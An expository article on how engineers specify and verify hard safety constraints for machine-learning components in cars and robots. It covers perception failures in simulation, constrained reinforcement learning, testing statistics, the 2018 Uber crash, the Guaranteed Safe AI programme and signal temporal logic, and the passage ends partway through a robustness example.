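# Specifying hard safety constraints for machine-learning systems in cyber-physical products

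## Learned components in physical products and what a hard safety constraint is

A cyber-physical system is a product in which software reads sensors and moves or controls something physical. Cars, aircraft, warehouse robots and many medical devices are examples. For decades engineers wrote the software in these products by hand. Many products now also contain learned components, which are parts of the software, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training data. A learned component often handles perception, turning camera images or radar echoes into facts such as the distance to the next car. Some learned components also choose the actions.

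Engineers want to guarantee, for example, that a car does not hit the car in front or that a robot arm does not strike the worker beside it. Such a guarantee is a hard constraint, a condition that every permitted execution of the system must satisfy and that nobody may trade against speed, comfort or cost. For a machine to decide whether a given behaviour satisfies the constraint, someone has to write it as a formal specification, a requirement in a language with exact semantics.

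### The loop from camera to brakes

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) describes a car that follows another car along a lane and keeps its distance in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In each camera image, one neural network, YOLO v8n, finds the car ahead, and another, LaneNet, finds the lane markings. The software uses their output and a depth camera to compute three numbers: the distance to the car ahead, the distance from the lane's centre, and the angle between the car's heading and the lane. A controller written in conventional code turns these numbers into throttle, brake and steering commands. The car moves, the camera delivers the next image, and the loop repeats.

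The state of this system is the list of quantities that describe the physical situation at one moment: the position, heading and speed of both cars, together with the true values of the three numbers that the networks try to estimate. Some states are unsafe. Miao and colleagues count a state as unsafe if the following car is half a lane width or more from the lane's centre, or if its distance to the lead car has shrunk to one vehicle length or less. An execution is the sequence of states that the system runs through from a given start, and one equation generates it:

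xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, g(h(xₜ, e)))

In the equation, perception *h* turns the state *x* and the environment *e* (fog, rain, light) into an observation, the controller *g* turns the observation into a command, and the vehicle's physics *f* turn the state and command into the next state. The system is safe over a set of environments and starting states if no execution from those states in those environments ever enters an unsafe state.

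Miao and colleagues ran 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 ended safely when the simulator gave the controllers the true distances and angles, but only the nine clear-weather runs did when the networks estimated them. In the other 45, the car hit the car ahead or left its lane. The networks' estimates caused these failures, because the roads, controllers and physics were the same in both sets of runs. The researchers chose the five bad kinds of weather to stress the networks, so the results don't show how often an ordinary drive would fail.

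For this car, "the weather is clear" is an environment assumption, a condition outside the system that a guarantee depends on. Manufacturers combine such conditions into an operational design domain, the stated roads, weather, speeds and tasks in which the product is meant to work. The domain can be very small. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents SMIRK, a research system that brakes a simulated car for pedestrians. Its domain is a single-lane asphalt country road with clear markings, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. The car travels at up to 70 km/h with no other traffic, and there is at most one pedestrian, who moves at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The developers chose these ideal conditions so that they could complete a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a product is acceptably safe in a stated use.

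The car also needs a way to detect when it has left its domain. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, ask for assumptions that the system can monitor efficiently while it runs. This is hard to achieve. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a car that uses computer vision to check for fog. If the check relies on a learned component, it makes errors too.

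### From hazard to test

Safety engineers had a working method long before neural networks. They list the hazards, rate the risk of each, devise safeguards, write safety requirements for the system and then for its hardware and software, build to those requirements, test against them, and monitor the product in service. The car industry rates risk in a fixed form, which *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark built from 3,000 industrial cases, reproduces. Engineers judge how often a dangerous situation arises, how badly it could hurt people, and whether those involved could still avert the harm. These three ratings determine an integrity level, which specifies how stringent the safety work has to be. The engineers then write a safety goal for the hazard and state how long a fault may last before harm follows. They merge similar goals and give the merged goal the highest level among them, as *Towards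 Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) describes.

For the following car with a conventional distance sensor, the chain might start with the hazard that the car fails to brake when the lead car slows. The goal is then to keep a minimum distance. The requirement is that the sensor report the gap to within half a metre, twenty times a second. The test places targets at known distances in front of the sensor. An engineer can check each link in the chain against the one before it.

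SMIRK's developers carried the same chain down to a neural network, and the wording changes along the chain. They started from two hazards. If the system misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian is likely to die, though the driver can still brake. "Ghost braking", an emergency stop without cause, can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it. The developers therefore required that SMIRK shall brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. At the next level, the network shall identify pedestrians "in all valid scenarios" in which the radar puts the time to collision under four seconds, and shall reject input that does not resemble its training data. The level below that contains numerical targets: 93% accuracy within 80 metres, at most 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 metres, and false detections at no more than 0.1% per image. The lowest level contains requirements on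 the data, such as images of pedestrians from every angle and at every distance from 10 to 100 metres.

The second-level requirement is to detect all pedestrians, but the third level requires only 93%. The developers lowered the figure deliberately, because nobody knows how to train a network that finds every pedestrian, and a requirement that no network can meet is useless to testers. As a result, meeting the lower-level requirements no longer proves that the top-level one is met. Misses are not independent from one image to the next, because consecutive images show the same person in the same coat under the same light. If they were independent, a 7% miss rate would do little harm, since five misses in a row would happen fewer than twice in a million sequences. To address this, the developers added a requirement that, in 99% of five-image sequences, the network miss a pedestrian in at most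 one image, but it sets no limit on misses in the other 1%.

In traditional design every component has a written functional specification, but the National Academies observe that the specification for a learned component is a set of training examples. This specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example for every combination of camera image and laser scan. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that the network's response to an input between two training examples will lie between their labels.

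*Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) surveys research on these problems and finds few concrete remedies. Each retraining changes the network's behaviour and weakens its link to the requirement it was traced to. Training labels can also be inconsistent. The paper cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time. "Pedestrian" is unlikely to be easier to label consistently, because the word has no agreed boundary. The usual performance scores, such as recall, the share of real pedestrians the network finds, do not translate directly into safe or unsafe operation, because a missed pedestrian may be on a distant pavement or directly in front of the vehicle.

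### A condition on every execution

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, give the standard formula for a hard constraint. Take a function *c* of the state, the command and any outside disturbance, and choose it so that a positive value means trouble. For the following car, *c* can be the required minimum distance minus the actual distance. The constraint is then:

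c ≤ 0 at every time step

The formula contains no average or probability, and nothing else the car achieves can offset a violation. If a single execution violates the formula at any moment, the system does not satisfy it.

The constraint must hold at every time step, including future ones, so it is not enough for the current state to be safe. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 15 metres from a stationary lorry. It has hit nothing, so its state is still safe. But if its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 25 metres to stop, and no controller can prevent a collision. To keep satisfying the constraint, the system must stay inside a control invariant set, which is a set of safe states from which some available action always keeps it inside the set. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) expresses this idea as a number for each state. Each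 way of driving from that state has a worst value that the constraint function reaches, and the number is the smallest of these worst values. If it is zero or less, the constraint is still enforceable from that state. If it is positive, a violation is unavoidable and the controller can only make it smaller.

### Penalties, budgets and probabilities

Learning algorithms seldom receive a safety rule in that form. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its policy, its rule for choosing actions, to collect more of a numerical reward. The easiest way to include safety is to subtract a penalty from the reward when something goes wrong, but a large enough gain can outweigh any fixed penalty. Suppose that speeding gains 0.5 per trip and adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision, which the designer penalises at 1,000. The expected penalty is only 0.1, so a policy that correctly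 maximises reward will speed, for a net gain of 0.4. Reversing that result would take a penalty above 5,000, and a shortcut that gains 2 at the same risk would need a penalty above 20,000.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worked out what prices researchers had been setting. They could score nine published reward functions on two simple outcomes: a car that stays parked, and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. For a finer test they added a third outcome, a successful trip, and looked for the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. With a reward of 1 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −1,000 for crashing, for example, the two break even at 1,000 successful trips per crash. If trips are 10 km long, such a reward approves of any car that crashes less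 than about once in 10,000 km. None of the nine published functions required safer driving than that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17, and the strictest would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues exempt from real-world standards.)

Designers have a practical reason to keep collision penalties low. For a learner that still drives badly, a heavy penalty can make standing still the best policy, so it never learns to drive. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start from a better policy or raise the penalty gradually as the driving improves. This addresses the training problem, but a collision in the finished reward is still a finite penalty that other rewards can outweigh.

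A constrained Markov decision process models step-by-step decisions in which the agent maximises reward while keeping the expected total of a separate quantity, such as collisions, within a limit. Saving time therefore cannot justify exceeding that limit. The weakness is that the limit applies only to an average. A limit of 0.001 collisions per run permits an average of one collision in 1,000 runs, or 1,000 collisions a day for a fleet that makes a million trips a day. The limit also does not control where the collisions occur. If one run in 100 meets fog, a policy that crashes in a tenth of the foggy runs and in no others meets the limit exactly.

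*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) criticizes the standard model for this averaging of high-cost runs with low-cost ones, and for letting low early costs make room for high later ones. It proposes requiring the constraint to hold for the rest of the run after every history the system can reach. The foggy policy would then fail, because once fog has arrived, the expected number of collisions in the rest of the run is 0.1. Setting the budget to zero would also work in theory, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if practically every run has zero cost. But the usual algorithms work from samples and approach a budget through successive corrections. Li and colleagues point out that individual runs can violate the underlying condition even when the expected-cost problem is solved optimally.

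A third substitute bounds the probability of a violation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the system to stay in the safe set over the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number the designer picks. Brunke and colleagues set the bound for each time step instead, so it is worth checking which of the two a claim refers to. At ten steps a second, an hour's drive has 36,000 steps. If the steps fail independently, a guarantee of 99.999% per step leaves a 30% chance of at least one violation in that hour.

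If each step in violation adds 1 to the cost, limiting the probability of a collision over the whole run to 0.001 is equivalent to limiting the expected cost to 0.001, because a collision ends the run. The two limits differ when a violation can last for more than one step. A car that drifts out of its lane for 500 steps adds 500 to the cost but counts as one failed run under the probability bound. In the formula of Brunke and colleagues, that bound becomes a hard constraint only when the required probability of satisfying it is 1.

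The weaker forms are popular because, as *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, a method that works with penalties needs no explicit model of the vehicle or its surroundings; the agent learns the safety aspects from experience. Hard constraints need accurate models and often make a system more cautious than necessary. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends using penalties during training and a safety filter in operation. The filter is a component that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would break the constraint. This division makes sense because the penalties teach the policy to avoid most violations, but only the filter can provide the guarantee.

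### What a proof covers

Verification means showing that a system satisfies its specification, and formal verification does so with mathematical proof or an exhaustive search by machine. Seshia and colleagues reduce it to three inputs: a model of the system, a model of the environment, and the property to check. The tool returns yes or no. With a "no" it usually supplies a counterexample, an execution that shows how the property fails. (They also use the term for simulation-based searches that hunt for such executions without proving that none exist.)

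For the car following another, the system is the vehicle with its controller and networks, the environment is the lead car's behaviour plus weather and light, and the property is that the distance stays above a minimum. Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, writes the property for a similar emergency-braking car as G (dist > Δ) in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. G means "at every moment" and Δ is the minimum distance. The formula does not mention the neural network, so an engineer can write it without defining what a car looks like in pixels, which nobody can do.

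That moves much of the difficulty into the model of the environment. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, 15 metres apart, with equal brakes and no delay in reacting, and only the model of the lead car's behaviour changes. If the lead car can brake only as hard as its brakes allow, the gap never closes and the answer is yes. If the lead car can also hit a barrier and stop instantly, the following car needs 25 metres to stop but has only 15, and the tool returns that crash as its counterexample. If the lead car never slows at all, even a controller with no brakes passes, provided it holds its speed.

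People who verify chips and device drivers traditionally err on the side of caution by modelling an environment that allows more behaviours than the real one. Seshia and colleagues doubt that this works for rush-hour traffic. It may be impossible even to list the relevant variables, and a model in which anything can happen produces so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless.

A "hard" constraint is always hard relative to a model and its assumptions. Brunke and colleagues write that safety guarantees in their field can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement. Li and colleagues call their constraint hard "at the level of the formulation", and because their method learns from data which states are still safe, they measure the trained policy's safety by experiment. In the equation for the following car, the environment *e* appears only inside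 the perception function, so in this model fog can blind the camera but ice cannot lengthen the braking distance. A proof built on that equation would still be mathematically correct on a frozen road, even though the car would slide into the one in front.

Verification cannot find a fault of this kind, because the fault is in the specification itself. Finding it requires validation, which means showing that the specification matches what its authors and users meant. The National Academies distinguish verification, which checks whether the system was built correctly, from validation, which checks whether the right system was built. For example, a car that brakes to a halt and never moves again will not run into the car ahead, so it satisfies the distance property. Miao and colleagues had to rule out that solution by also requiring that any correction interfere as little as possible. They kept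 this requirement soft because interference has no obvious measure.

Validating requirements is mostly a matter of people reading them. The National Academies suggest that several teams write the requirements independently and compare the results. For *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, reviewers from automotive research and development formally inspected the requirements document. The inspection produced two requirements missing from the first draft, one that the network must detect pedestrians of any size and one that it must detect them whatever their appearance. Another requirement covers pedestrians in any pose, but only if they are upright, so a network could meet the whole specification and still fail to detect a person lying on the road.

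## The argument for stating hard constraints formally, and the objections to it

Writing SMIRK's requirements in a formal language would not have prevented the gap in them, because the developers could have forgotten people lying on the road in any notation. Many engineers still think that a hard constraint on a product with learned components must be stated formally. They argue that training data and rewards do not state the constraint, that several kinds of assurance need a condition a machine can evaluate, that testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates, and that precise writing exposes omissions. Each premise faces a serious objection, and some are better supported than others.

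### Data and rewards

Many different rules fit the same training examples. The National Academies describe a classifier that learned to tell bears from dogs by treating snow in the background as evidence of a bear, a rule that was consistent with its training images. This problem especially affects safety constraints, because recordings of competent driving contain few of the moments just before a crash. If drivers in the recordings usually keep 30 metres apart, the data do not show whether they need that gap or merely had light traffic. Using a reward does not solve the problem, because it only sets a penalty for collisions, which other rewards can outweigh.

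Critics object that nobody can formally specify what a vision network should do. Engineers use neural networks for vision because they could not write the rules themselves. Seshia and colleagues reply that engineers should constrain the whole vehicle, as the minimum-distance formula does, rather than the network. For testing the network itself, they would accept a "likely specification", which software infers from examples of behaviour and which need not be exact.

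That reply works well for collisions, because distance is a physical quantity, but less well for a rule such as "drive considerately near a school". *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they specify. It argues that the gap arises partly because developers hand over decisions that used to depend on human intuition or ethical judgement. So the premise is true, but it does not follow that someone can state every constraint the data leave out.

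### Conditions a machine can evaluate

A verification tool needs a property to prove, and a safety filter has to decide many times a second whether to let an action through. Rueß and Burton give the example of an automatic emergency brake. Let S be the set of safe states and EB(S) the set of states that the car can reach when the emergency brake takes over from a state in S. The brake is safe if

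EB(S) ⊆ S

which means that braking from a safe state never takes the car out of the safe set. Nobody can check this until someone has defined exactly which states belong to S. The same holds for tests. A person could watch the 54 simulated drives that Miao and colleagues ran, but a developer who simulates a million needs a program to score them.

Developers could automate such judgements without writing the condition down by training a second neural network on human ratings to label each drive safe or unsafe. This is useful for picking out drives for people to review, but the network's standard lies in its own training data, so the same problem remains. If the network mislabels one drive in 1,000, it will produce about 1,000 wrong labels in a million drives, too many to confirm that the car fails less than once in a million. A proof that used the network's labels as the safety condition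 would show only that the network labels every execution safe.

The word "formal" may suggest more than the premise requires. One line of ordinary code that compares the gap with a minimum satisfies it, because the code has exact semantics. But the code uses the perception system's estimate of the gap. In fog, a filter that relied on the same networks as the controller would check the correct condition using an inaccurate estimate.

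### How much failure-free testing is enough

Assume that a system fails at a constant rate of r failures per hour and that failures are independent. The probability of seeing no failure in T hours is then e^(−rT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, a tester needs a test so long that a system failing at exactly rate r would have at most a 5% chance of passing it:

e^(−rT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

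Aviation engineers commonly require that catastrophic failures in airliners occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate takes three billion failure-free hours, which is about 342,000 years for one machine running day and night, or 34 years for ten thousand machines.

A clean test record can be weaker evidence than it appears. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hypothetical car that drives a million miles without intervention by its test driver, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. By the formula above, the confidence in that conclusion is 63%, and reaching 95% would take three million miles without an intervention. The paper adds that even this inference could stop holding, for instance if human drivers became more aggressive around automated cars once they were used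 to them.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the calculation to road deaths. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. An automated car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it did no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

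### Driverless fleets as rival evidence

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed. The company's figures imply about 3 serious crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers, and about 78 airbag crashes, compared with 435.

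This is the best evidence against the claim that testing cannot settle questions of safety. Mileage has shown that these cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and nobody needed a formal specification to count the crashes. Distances that looked prohibitive in 2016 are now routine. At the Waymo fleet's pace of more than four million miles a week, 275 million miles takes less than 16 months. (That figure still applies only to a record with no deaths. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.)

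The aviation target remains out of reach. At an average of 25 mph, three billion hours is 75 billion miles, which the fleet would need about 360 years to drive. Whether cars should meet that target is a separate question. At the same speed, human drivers cause a death about once in 3.7 million hours, so a limit of one failure per billion hours would be roughly 270 times stricter than the human rate.

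Totals also hide what happens in particular places and situations. In Atlanta, Waymo reported 94% fewer airbag crashes than the human benchmark over 5.4 million miles. Human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30% chance of recording none, so the Atlanta record alone is weak evidence about such crashes. A fleet can also have a low crash rate and still break one rule repeatedly, as when Waymo cars passed stopped school buses.

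Software updates cause a further difficulty because the formula assumes that the system stays the same throughout the test. Strictly, each update restarts the count. On Waymo's figures, human drivers have a serious crash about once in 4.7 million miles, so a new release needs about 14 million miles without one before mileage alone shows that it is at least as safe. The whole fleet would take three and a half weeks to drive that far, and the public would be exposed to any new fault during that time. Waymo points out that its results held up while it added airports and merged service areas. This is good evidence that the company manages change well, but it does not measure how safe the newest release is.

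A formal constraint still applies after a system is updated, so a tool can check the new version against it before release. However, the proof for the old version does not carry over. Seshia and colleagues say that verification must either allow for changes in the learned component or be repeated as the component changes. Repeating it takes computing time instead of test driving, provided that the tools can handle a system of the product's size.

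Developers can also support a claim about a very low failure rate by calculating it from the failure rates of the system's parts. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one obstacle in 30,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in 900 million. Testing each sensor separately then takes about 90,000 obstacles, while testing the pair directly would take 2.7 billion. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of analysis, but it depends on the misses being independent, and fog can cause both sensors to miss the same obstacle.

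### What Uber's software made no provision for

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car, a modified Volvo, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, and that the software tracked her until the car hit her. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then switched between the two several times before settling on a bicycle.

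These labels mattered because the software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for its class. A vehicle's goal was to follow its lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Whenever a label changed, the software stopped using the object's past positions. As a result, it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object that was either standing still or moving along the next lane. It predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact.

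Another rule then delayed braking for one second, because avoiding the collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared. Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, and the delay gave the software time to confirm the hazard or the operator time to take over. If braking within the limit could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car hit her at 39 mph. A rough calculation, which ignores the time brakes take to build up force, suggests that braking at the limit from the moment of the prediction would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph.

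The software therefore had no provision for a pedestrian intending to cross outside a crosswalk, for an object whose label changed as it moved, or for hard braking when a crash was unavoidable. Fortune (2019) quoted an NTSB document: "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." The final NTSB report adds the slight qualification that the software could have predicted the crossing from her speed if it had consistently recognised her as a pedestrian.

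Uber knew that people crossed roads this way. Its operators had reported such encounters, and their training covered them. Its fleet had also driven the route about 50,000 times, but Uber had not turned this knowledge or experience into a requirement for the software.

A formal constraint could have helped here. To state formally that the car must never reach a place where a person might be, an engineer has to define where a person might go in the next few seconds. The assumption that pedestrians enter the road only at crosswalks would then have been written down as an environment assumption, and anyone who had driven in Tempe could have rejected it. After the crash, Uber changed its software to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere and to keep an object's past positions when its label changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software braked more than four seconds before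 the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

The braking rule was exact, and the software followed it exactly. That precision helped the investigators see what was wrong with the rule, but it had not led Uber's engineers to see the flaw beforehand. The software was not the only cause of the crash. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. This premise has the weakest support of the four. Exact writing gives reviewers more chances to notice an omission, but it does not ensure that they will.

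### Guaranteed Safe AI and ARIA's programme

Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Sanjit Seshia, make the most ambitious version of the argument. They define a "guaranteed safe" AI system by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification within the world model. In the example of one car following another, the world model would include how hard the lead car can brake and how far off the camera's estimates can be.

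The strongest guarantee is a proof that covers every input, which corresponds to a hard constraint. A weaker one is a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm, and the weakest is an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation. Ideally, public deliberation would decide how much risk the specification allows. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the change they want with the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the value of theory, but bridge engineers relied on estimates and safety margins and never proved that a bridge would stand.

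The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to safety and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. In the 2017 paper, Seshia and co-authors had doubted whether cautious models could work in rush-hour traffic. The framework makes that problem explicit but does not solve it.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding an attempt to put the framework into practice through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme, which began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and ends in late 2027. ARIA originally wanted to show AI working under mathematical guarantees in business and safety-critical settings. It hoped that success would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks for such guarantees.

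The plan has since changed twice. ARIA stopped a competition to fund specialised AI models because Dalrymple expected general models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway, as he explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The agency moved the £18 million to software tools for writing and checking formal models. It then cancelled a planned second round of cyber-physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, while letting existing projects finish. *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan that Ammann published as the new director in May 2026, adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

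ARIA cancelled the second round before anyone could find out whether guarantees for physical products would work, so their failure was not the reason for these changes. The revised plan still names medical-device controllers, car electronics and robots working near people as possible applications, but only once the tools have matured. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists theoretical work, including a project on certificates for temporal logic, and its open funding is for cybersecurity.

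Ammann's main precedent is HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. The result is substantial, but it concerns intruders taking over the software and does not show that the helicopter will avoid hitting a hillside.

### Proofs about models and accidents in the world

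Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) sets out the sceptical case in detail. Dickson argues that a proof applies to a system of symbols and never directly to the world. His example is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers verified that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself, or even about defective transistors in the computer. Historically, about half of all Mars missions failed, and software accounted for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

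Dickson raises further problems that apply directly to cars. Predicting what will happen in the world requires accurate measurements of its present state as well as a good model. Even with a correct proof, a buyer cannot easily tell whether a machine matches the one in the proof. A car's brakes may match the proof when it leaves the factory but stop matching as the pads wear. Dickson notes that no self-driving car comes with a formal guarantee that it will not crash. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar point about biology, where the models that such proofs would need are far beyond present science. This is a serious obstacle for medical devices whose safety depends on how a patient's body responds.

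Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, goes further and argues that the limits are fundamental. One argument is that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, so every known method can become impractically slow as the problem grows. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because chip designers' verification tools routinely solve large logic problems that are also NP-complete. Dickson's objection about models is more serious, because faster computation does not resolve it.

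Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, replied in the comments on Dickson's essay that he agreed with most of its specific points but not its conclusion. He wrote that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems because they can design systems that can be verified. He argued that each branch of engineering already has formal models and rules for safe design, and he expected AI to make proofs quick and easy to produce.

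ARIA's change of plan suggests that he was right about the proofs. But proofs that are easy to produce do not supply a world model or a specification, a point Dickson had already made about help from AI. Ammann now similarly says that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must examine carefully.

Another commenter distinguished between what developers can and cannot specify. They can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, because the condition involves only the program's own commands. But since they cannot write down every way in which the rest of the world might break, they cannot prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server. "Never press the throttle and the brake together" is like the motor condition, while "never contribute to an accident"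 is much closer to the server one. There is the same disagreement about driving rules that their inventors call provably safe.

Safety margins allow for some of the differences between the model and the real world. If tests show that a car can slow by 8 metres per second every second, its designers can assume 6. The modelled stopping distance from 20 metres per second then rises from 25 metres to 33, and the guarantee still holds with worn brake pads and on many wet roads, but not on ice, where the car might need 200 metres.

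### Where a formal statement is necessary

Engineers have to state a constraint exactly before they can prove that a system meets it, enforce it with a filter or score a million simulated drives against it. This matters most when failures are too rare to measure on the road or when new software has not yet driven far. Counting crashes is enough to find out whether robotaxis crash less often than people do. A proof can also be strong evidence in a safety case, but only for the model it covers.

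A rule for the Tempe road illustrates both sides. Suppose the car must always be able to stop before any point that a tracked object could reach at walking pace. A filter could enforce this rule, which does not depend on the labels that misled Uber's software. The rule would still fail if the sensors missed the pedestrian or she ran. Applied literally, it would also slow the car beside every pavement with someone on it.

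## Signal temporal logic, a language for constraints on physical behaviour

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for conditions that combine measured quantities with deadlines, such as "when the gap to the car ahead falls below 12 metres, brake hard within a second". Maler and Ničković introduced it in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (2004), and engineers now use it for cars, robots, aircraft and electronic circuits.

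### Grammar and meaning

A signal is a quantity that changes over time, such as the gap or the braking. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, give the grammar for signals recorded in discrete steps:

φ ::= true | μ(x) ≥ 0 | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂

The second item is a predicate, a statement about the signals that is true or false at each moment. For example, "the gap is at least 12 m" becomes gap − 12 ≥ 0. The symbols ¬ and ∧ mean "not" and "and", and "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) can be defined from them. U means "until". φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ holds now if φ₂ holds at some step between *a* and *b* steps from now, and φ₁ holds at every step before that. For example, (brake ≥ 4) U[0,3] (gap ≥ 12) means that the gap reaches at least 12 m within three steps and the car brakes at 4 m/s² or more until it does.

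Two more operators follow from "until":

- "Eventually", F[a,b] φ = true U[a,b] φ: φ holds at least once between *a* and *b* steps from now.
- "Always", G[a,b] φ = ¬F[a,b] ¬φ: φ holds at every step in that window.

Changing the order of the operators changes what a formula requires. In *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, Maler and Ničković require the absolute value of a voltage-like signal *x* to drop below 1 within 600 time units of a trigger and stay there for 300 time units. The core of the formula is F[0,600] G[0,300] (|x| < 1). If the operators are swapped to give G[0,300] F[0,600] (|x| < 1), a signal satisfies the formula even if |x| is below 1 only for an instant, 400 time units after the trigger.

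Definitions also vary between tools. In *ReasonSTL*, φ₁ may stop holding at the step where φ₂ becomes true. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (Melani, Bartocci and Chiari, 2025) requires φ₁ to hold at that step too, so the car in the example would still have to brake hard when the gap reaches 12 m. Such details are easy to get wrong. Ye and Yin found in *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) that leading language models translate only about 89% of requirements correctly at the first attempt.

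### The difference from linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is older and simpler than signal temporal logic (STL). It describes a sequence of steps in which named events are true or false at each step, and its operators have no durations. In LTL an engineer can write G (close → F braking), which means "whenever the car is close, it eventually brakes". A car that brakes an hour later satisfies this formula. The formula also treats gaps of 9 m and 1 m alike if both count as "close". In STL the engineer can write G[0,T] (gap < 10 → F[0,1] (brake ≥ 4)), where *T* is the length of the drive. This formula includes both the threshold and the deadline.

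LTL is enough when only the order of events matters, as in "the gripper does not open before the arm reaches the bin". It is also easy to process algorithmically, because a program can split each formula into what must hold now and what must hold at the next step. *Unfolding Continuous Time* (Yu, Lee and Bae, 2026) points out that this split does not work for continuous signals, because continuous time has no next instant. Many STL tools avoid this problem by working in discrete steps.

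### The robustness degree

A yes-or-no verdict does not show how close a run came to failure. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, show two signals that satisfy the same formula, one comfortably and the other so narrowly that a little noise makes it fail. They define the robustness degree, a number that measures by how much a run satisfies or violates a formula. Researchers also use "robustness" for a neural network's resistance to small changes in its input, which is a different property.

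A program computes the number, ρ, from the inside of the formula outwards:

- For a predicate μ(x) ≥ 0, ρ is the value of μ(x).
- For "not", ρ changes sign.
- For "and", ρ is the minimum of the two parts, and for "or" it is the maximum.
- For "always", ρ is the minimum over the window, and for "eventually" it is the maximum.

*Logic-based Resilience Computation of Power Systems Against Frequency Requirements* (2025) describes how the program calculates a value for "until". For each step at which φ₂ could take over from φ₁, the program takes the minimum of φ₂'s value at that step and all of φ₁'s values before it. It then takes the largest of these minimums.

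Suppose that at each step from 0 to 3, either the gap must be at least 12 m or braking must reach 4 m/s² at that step or the next:

G[0,3] (gap ≥ 12 ∨ F[0,1] (brake ≥ 4))

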